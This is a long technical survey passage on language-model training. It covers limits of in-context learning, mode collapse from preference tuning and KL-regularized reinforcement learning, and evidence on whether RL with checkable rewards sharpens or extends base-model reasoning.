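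As a thought experiment, the sceptics propose training a language model on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it. The finished model would then receive several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, along with questions that the books don't answer directly. The sceptics predict that it would fail.

The argument is based on how concepts depend on each other. Understanding eigenvectors requires knowing what a matrix does to a vector, and a textbook sentence about them assumes that knowledge. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If understanding a sentence takes more steps than there are layers, the model can't do it in one pass. For the next token it starts again at the first layer, with the same weights. A student also struggles with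 the sentence in her first week, but by the sixth week her brain has changed and the sentence is easy. Even if she had been given her later notes in the first week, she would still have needed weeks of study.

The main reply is that a model can do in writing what it cannot do in one pass, because it can write down a result and its first layer can then use that result when processing the new text. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence. It also keeps many of its internal activations for earlier tokens, so a clear explanation of a matrix can stay available in a form later tokens can use. Developers could use reinforcement learning to train the model to write explanations that suit it and to look for another when the first doesn't help.

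The sceptics answer that such notes only add to the textbook, and the model must still understand them with the weights it has. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 also carries at most 15.6 bits of information, whereas a single training step can adjust billions of weights. The disagreement is over whether any text could explain a deep new subject to a model that has none of its concepts.

Two experiments described earlier support different approaches. Treutlein and colleagues' model identified the hidden cities after training but not from examples in its prompt. This favours changing the weights, although the model was old, had far fewer examples in its prompt than in training, and could not reason in writing. Abreu and colleagues' model did better at two-step facts when it could write down the link, which favours notes. But it already knew both facts, so the result is weak evidence about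 learning new concepts.

A model trained only on text from before the 1850s, when Arthur Cayley developed the theory of matrices, would allow a more direct test. Much less text survives from that period than exists today, so the model might fail simply because it was weak. Researchers could check for this by training a second copy on the textbooks and comparing it with the one that had them only in its prompt. If the second copy did well and the first failed even with unlimited room for notes, the sceptics would have strong support.

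Even then, the limit would apply only to a model with fixed weights. Developers can collect a model's notes and successful work and train it on them every few weeks, which is also likelihood training. The sceptics doubt that a closed group of models could keep inventing useful concepts and teaching them to itself this way, and the arithmetic of model collapse gives some reason for caution if nobody checks the output. Others reply that much research, including AI research, needs few new concepts. The theorems AI systems proved in 2026 fit either view, because a proof can be new even if it uses only known concepts.

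## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

A base model that has learned from many writers can continue most prompts in many different ways. A chatbot built from it usually has a much smaller range. If asked several times for a joke about coffee, it may well give the same one each time. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives a few similar outputs where many different ones would be valid, and they often blame preference tuning.

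### What preference tuning aims for

In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

If 55% of raters prefer a, its score is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π₀ stand for the base model's probabilities and π for those of the model in training. The aim is to maximise

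J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π₀)

where D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is the base distribution times an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and put that into J. The base probabilities cancel, leaving

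J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so J is highest there. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, is designed to reach the same optimum but trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn that this objective can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and 55% of raters prefer the first. The tuned model gives the first answer 55% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, but 98% of the time at β = 0.05.

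### Raters like familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like and believe text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this habit is a major cause of mode collapse. They describe the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical, using the base model's log-probability to measure how typical it is:

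r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

In the optimum, the bonus becomes e^((α/β) ln π₀(y)), which is π₀(y) to the power α/β. Combined with the π₀(y) that was already there, this gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any bias toward typical text, α is positive and γ is above 1.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, though some of that preference may not be bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they come from log-probabilities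 per token and the formula uses the log-probabilities of whole answers.

Suppose three answers are equally good, and the base model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, the tuned model gives them about 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The chance that two people who ask the same question get the same answer rises from 38% to 64%.

This is the same operation as lowering the temperature to one third, applied to whole answers. Like majority voting, it helps when one answer is right and the base model already gives it most often. The share of Australian answers that name Canberra, for example, would rise from 60% to 89%. When many answers are good, it only makes the less common ones rarer.

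Raising the temperature afterwards can restore variety, but it also weakens the preference for better answers. If γ is 3, sampling whole answers at a temperature of 3 brings back the base model's proportions among equally good answers, but it also cuts the effect of true quality in the exponent to a third. An answer that quality alone had made 20 times as likely as a bad one would be only 2.7 times as likely. In practice, high temperatures also soon produce incoherent text.

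### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

Mode collapse needs no bias in the raters, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They look at the ratio between any two answers at the optimum:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the base model, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than another therefore remains a hundred times rarer. Better exploration or a better training algorithm would not help, because the collapsed model is the one that maximizes the objective.

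A common explanation of mode collapse, also given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the direction of the KL divergence. Likelihood training minimises D(p‖q), which is large when the model q assigns little probability to something in the data p. Reinforcement learning minimises D(π‖π*), which allows the model to concentrate on one high-reward region and leave out the others. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the penalty does not reliably prevent collapse, because it also changes the optimum, and the new optimum can be just as concentrated.

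*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives some probability to everything the base model could produce. That is true if collapse means that answers become impossible, but the guarantee is of little use to someone who wants ten different ideas and would have to draw 22,000 samples to see the second one.

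Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising average reward, with or without a penalty. In their simplified model of training, outcome i has probability pᵢ and advantage aᵢ, which is its reward minus the current average. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

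Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because a model learns more from the outcomes it produces more often. Suppose two right answers start at 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer starts at 50%. Both right answers earn the same reward, but the more common one gains faster. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right answers are at about 82% and 17%.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports that only while some outcomes have lower rewards than others. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. A KL penalty also pulls the model back toward the base model's proportions, so their account applies best when developers use a weak penalty or none.

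### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when a request has many possible good answers. They took 100 such requests that people had made to chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times at temperature 1. They turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and calculated the average similarity between answers to the same request. It was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

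Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. The 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two Alibaba models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These figures need a human comparison, which the study lacks. Fifty people describing the same phone case would also write similar things, and random pairs score low partly because they are about different subjects. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds that a single embedding score doesn't show how two answers are alike. But the repetition itself is well established. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a different embedding and found that repeated answers stayed close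 together for all 38 models it tested.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores agreed less with human ratings on answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since those answers differ less in quality. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, preference tuning will amplify the difference.

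*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at two sizes. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. The base model also answered 7 more than any other number, but its answers were much closer to uniform. This pattern is what one would expect if post-training raises the base model's probabilities to a power. In lists of ten random numbers, the base model repeated numbers about as often as a true random process does, while the post-trained versions usually avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random.

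A program can supply random numbers, but unpredictability also matters in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that had access to the probabilities of their moves and played the best reply to the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
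|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's released version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In a small contest judged by people, the base models also wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models wrote more pleasant ones. Raters can reasonably reward pleasantness, so developers might choose to accept some of the loss of originality again.

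### Where in post-training the variety goes

In these games, fine-tuning on demonstrations had already made the model more predictable. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. Two of the three lines of training used fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The third, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

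| Line of training | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Most of the loss came during fine-tuning on demonstrations, which is likelihood training. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning by two other models whose outputs were narrow, so copying them faithfully would produce narrow outputs too. The Instruct models' demonstrations came from more sources. But Instruct training also started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost, so differences between the two lines cannot be attributed to the data alone.

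The results for reinforcement learning don't fit well with the idea that maximising reward inevitably causes collapse. The Think line's variety rose slightly during reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty. Training may have stopped too early for a collapse to appear, or there may have been little variety left to lose. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning.

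Some of the loss in variety was an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers by repeating the measurement on correct answers only. On short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Counting distinct words would have missed this loss, because the tuned models used a more varied vocabulary than the base model.

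A base model may already be strongly biased toward certain outputs that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had the Llama 3.1 base model complete "time is" after a short introduction. Its metaphors varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same introduction, 87% of the metaphors were about a river. For the Olmo 3 base model, 85% were about a thief.

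Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on examples that included a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The tuned model never used the sandwich metaphor, and 48% of its metaphors were still about a river. When they instead added the comparison a model already used most, that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences but cannot introduce new ones. This conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. Recent base models have also been trained on plenty of text written by chatbots, and the cheerful opening may work by making the model imitate a chatbot.

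Using a larger model does not prevent this narrowing, because a larger model can copy a narrow dataset more exactly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much features such as the setting and the main character's name varied in stories written by base and post-trained models from two families. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among post-trained models, the larger ones wrote less varied stories. In the researchers' own fine-tuning runs, outputs were less varied when models fitted the demonstrations more closely or trained on more of them.

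### Models that are too varied

If fine-tuning copies the variety of its data, varied data should produce a varied model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this using collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it should resemble, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much.

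Three of the four small instruction-tuned models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on answers to three large social surveys. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar two programs were in structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

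There is a mathematical reason for this. If C is the collision probability, p the human distribution and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(p‖q)

The divergence on the right is the part of the loss that likelihood training can remove. At a divergence of 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model trained on too little data can be too certain or too uncertain, and Cao and colleagues' drifting models became too uncertain, but likelihood training has no built-in tendency to collapse. The guarantee applies only to the distribution in the training data, so it doesn't help when two other models wrote the demonstrations.

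### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a model for five answers with their probabilities, a method called Verbalized Sampling. This helps because the most likely response to a request for one coffee joke is always the same joke, while the most likely list of five contains several. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

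Asking for a list can provide most of the benefit. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities (Verbalized Sampling), though the probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Changing how the model samples is less effective. Jiang and colleagues used min-p, which allows a temperature of 2 by excluding tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and still found similarities above 0.8 in 61% of cases.

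Other remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give good but rare answers a bonus large enough to cancel the base model's preference for common ones. In the example of three equally good answers, with β at 0.3, a bonus of 0.15 for the 30% answer and 0.27 for the 20% answer would give each of the three a probability of one third. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality. In open-ended writing, however, an answer can be rare only because its wording is odd, and the bonus would reward odd wording too.

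Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, while their method found all four. The method requires deciding when two outcomes count as the same, which is easy for squares on a grid but hard for poems. It can also give mediocre answers too much probability. For example, a hundred answers with a reward of 0.1 would together leave only 9% for one answer with a reward of 1.

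The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare, high-quality answers in the preference data or reward novelty directly. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance. Springer and colleagues add short descriptions of topic and content to the documents in the first stage of training, so the model learns to write a description before the text. Post-training then changes how the model writes from a description but not which descriptions it produces. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the post-trained and base models. This method is one of the most convincing fixes because it deals with the narrow demonstrations directly, but developers can't add it to a model they have already trained.

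### Lost from the model, or only from its defaults

The success of list prompts suggests that tuned models retain much of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues disagree, and conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. They found that switching off a Think model's written reasoning did not make its answers more varied. That rules out the written reasoning as the cause, but they did not try asking for several answers at once. Springer and colleagues did, and also had models brainstorm ideas before writing. Both methods increased variety, but neither made the answers as varied as those of the base models.

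Dierking and colleagues tested whether a tuned model can still express a view that it no longer gives by default. They used questions about everyday decisions where two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different reasonable answers. They fine-tuned three models toward one side, then asked new questions with and without an instruction to answer from the other side. Without the instruction, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. They could follow the instruction at first, but this ability declined as training went on. DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences had the same effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

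Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. Training the models only to recognise such answers restored much of their ability to produce them and left their defaults mostly unchanged. The models had probably kept much of the underlying knowledge, although they may have relearned some of it. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and commercial post-training combines many aims, so the loss in released models could be much smaller.

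For a user, a very rare answer can be almost the same as a lost one. Suppose the base model gives four equally good answers 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of the time. With γ at 3, the tuned model gives the last answer about once in 160,000 samples. A hundred samples from the base model would probably include that answer, but a hundred from the tuned model almost certainly would not, unless a different prompt made it more likely.

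## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs a way to check answers but no solutions to copy. This could in principle take a model well beyond its training data, as it did for programs that play Go. But the model learns only from its own attempts, so some researchers think this training only makes it more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. Others have evidence that it lets the model find solutions it couldn't produce before.

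### One training step

Most experiments on this question use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. The model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

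The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage. Each update is limited in how far it can move a token's probability, so that a few lucky attempts don't change the model too much.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65, so rarer successes count for more. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems.

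Since the checker looks only at the final answer, a bad step in a successful attempt shares in the reward. Comparing attempts within a group corrects some of this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what happens to any feature of the attempts, such as a particular shortcut. If n attempts succeed, and the feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, the push on that feature is proportional to

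k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Reinforcement learning pushes on the shortcut in proportion to its rate among successes minus its rate among failures, 2/4 − 3/4. The result is negative, so the shortcut becomes rarer even though half the successes contain it. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, discards the failures and uses likelihood training to make the model imitate its own successes, so it copies the shortcut too.

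### Rare solutions and missing ones

GRPO can only reward attempts that the model samples. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 0.8% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model gives every token some probability, so no solution has a probability of exactly zero. But training is very unlikely to sample a solution that comes up once in a billion attempts.

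Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with a large k because testing only one attempt can make an existing ability look new. Suppose the original model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 50%. With a single attempt per problem, the model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time, which looks like a new ability. But if p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would therefore solve 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%, of them, and the change would be described as sharpening an ability it already had.

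A run of failures doesn't prove that the base model can't produce a solution. A model with a 0.01% chance of success on each attempt will fail 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time.

Long solutions make the distinction even harder to draw. Suppose a problem takes ten choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 93%, it succeeds in 48% of attempts. The same training would raise its success rate on a problem with 20 such choices from one in a million to 23%, even if it included no problems that long. Pass@1,024 would almost certainly show a new ability on the longer problem, although the model has only become more reliable at choices it already got right half the time.

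### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six tests ranging from school word problems to competition questions. They also tested programming and questions about images.

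The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models improved faster as the number of attempts grew and overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a quantitative test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

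Less varied output accounts for part of the loss. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. The six training algorithms they tried differed little in their results. All of them left one-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts, so even as a way of sharpening the base model, the training was far from complete.

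They also found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model could easily have written them, but they checked only two problems. Karan and Du's sampling method, which sharpens a base model's distribution over whole answers without further training, provides better support. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that this method came close to GRPO's results on a standard mathematics test.

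Yue and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its own base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning cannot. Distillation is likelihood training on a stronger model's solutions, so it is unsurprising that the distilled model gained new abilities. The comparison doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's ability came from, and DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

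### Counting problems gained and lost

A model's average score can stay level while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared results question by question, allowing thousands of attempts at many of them. They mainly studied ProRL, a project that applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, with several measures to keep its output varied. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved.

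Chance alone would produce both gains and losses, but their numbers should be roughly equal. The imbalance is smaller than it looks because the starting model had already solved about three quarters of the 3,404 questions, so more questions could be lost than gained. The trained model solved 5.7% of the questions the starting model had not solved, and failed to solve 6.8% of those the starting model had solved.

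Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the starting model and the trained one reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. This sharpening is extremely useful. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained one only 30%.

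A model can learn mathematics without these losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning matched or improved on the starting model's coverage in all six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it in four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning was ahead with one attempt (41% against 36%) but well behind with 256 (55% against 67%).

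### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even when the questions are not multiple-choice. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, so within 1,024 attempts it would guess the correct answer to about 64% of the problems at least once.

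*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

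They also explain why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are then

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

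As long as α is larger than β, GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. The proof concerns the average direction of training on the problems in the training set. GRPO can reinforce correct reasoning only if an attempt in the group already contains it, so the proof does not imply that the reasoning is new. The effect can also be slow. In the researchers' training run, many right answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

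Lucky answers can't explain all the crossing curves. A program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck, yet Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. For the hardest AIME problems it had solved, they found one for five of six, excluding one unclear case. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva, which they attributed to a mismatch with the training problems. Their judge could also favour trained models if it tends to mark brief but sound arguments as incomplete.

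### Building solutions from parts

ProRL provides a few counterexamples. On three kinds of puzzle, one of them another graph-colouring task, its first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. But it is hard to know what was missing from a model trained on much of the internet, so other researchers have built tasks where they control what the model has been trained on.

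*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025). They first trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but not on the combination f(g(x)). They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have had a general tendency to combine functions.

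One study trained a small network from scratch on strings made from 20 letters, with rules such as "b may become dff". The training data consisted of long chains in which each step applied one rule, forwards or backwards. The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, undoing one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the network needs valid shortcuts that its training data never contained.

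Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, so its average chance of success per attempt was very likely below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so they could see how the network changed during training. At first it became better at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds of training it began to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". By about 12,500 rounds, merged steps outnumbered single ones. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could earn it too. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO kept them rare.

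The training problems covered only the three easier levels. The network found its shortcuts at these levels, where it sometimes succeeded, and could then use them at harder levels where it had never succeeded. GRPO cannot reward an attempt the model never samples, but rewarding attempts at easier problems can still make that attempt likely, because the same weights produce the attempts at every problem.

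Whether reinforcement learning found the shortcuts depended heavily on what the network had learned earlier. It did not reliably find them when the original data rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, even if the data had just as many overall.

The researchers then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After initial fine-tuning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, respectively. In seven of the nine circuits where the researchers looked for it, the model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

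This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model practically never uses. These procedures are only modestly new, since each is a shortcut that condenses steps the model could already carry out. The token limit made the shortcuts necessary, and with a higher limit the starting model might have solved some of the problems one step at a time.

Two less tightly controlled studies also found that training on combinations helps models with larger ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the calculation in ways they had not practised, although some arrangements stayed difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving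 the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems.

### When the parts are not enough

A similar experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, June 2026) gave the opposite result. The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model a form of arithmetic in which invented symbols stand for numbers, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

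Another of their experiments shows how much reinforcement learning can achieve just by teaching a model when to use each method it already knows. Some of the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data ran forwards from the starting value and others ran backwards from the result, and each method suited one of two types of problem. A model that had learned both chose between them at random, as expected if it copied the mixed data faithfully, and scored 47% on problems longer than those in its fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95.7%, mainly by matching the method to the problem. Models that knew only one method reached 58.3% with the forward method and 50.8% with the backward one. A model can also learn which source to follow from likelihood training, but only if the data shows which one suits each question. The data in this experiment didn't, so the model had to learn this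 from the reward.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on sequences of operations, using lists, search trees and other data structures. Training on single operations, such as inserting one item, often improved those operations but did little for long sequences of them. Training on sequences improved the sequences and generally preserved or improved the single operations too. A small test on calls to software tools showed the same pattern.

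Part of the reason is that small errors accumulate over a sequence, as they can when a model writes a long text. A sequence also leads to situations that rarely come up in single exercises, where the error rate may be higher. He and colleagues bound the chance of failing a sequence by

C · ε

where ε is the error rate on the single exercises, and C measures how poorly those exercises cover the situations in a sequence. C is at least as large as the number of steps when the model can reach every step without a mistake. If the exercises leave out some situations entirely, even a perfect score on them guarantees nothing. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics, where models often passed 69% on two separately trained skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.

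### Bringing hard problems within reach

If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, developers can show it a few solutions first. Cai and colleagues began each round of training by finding problems that the model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO to a larger set.

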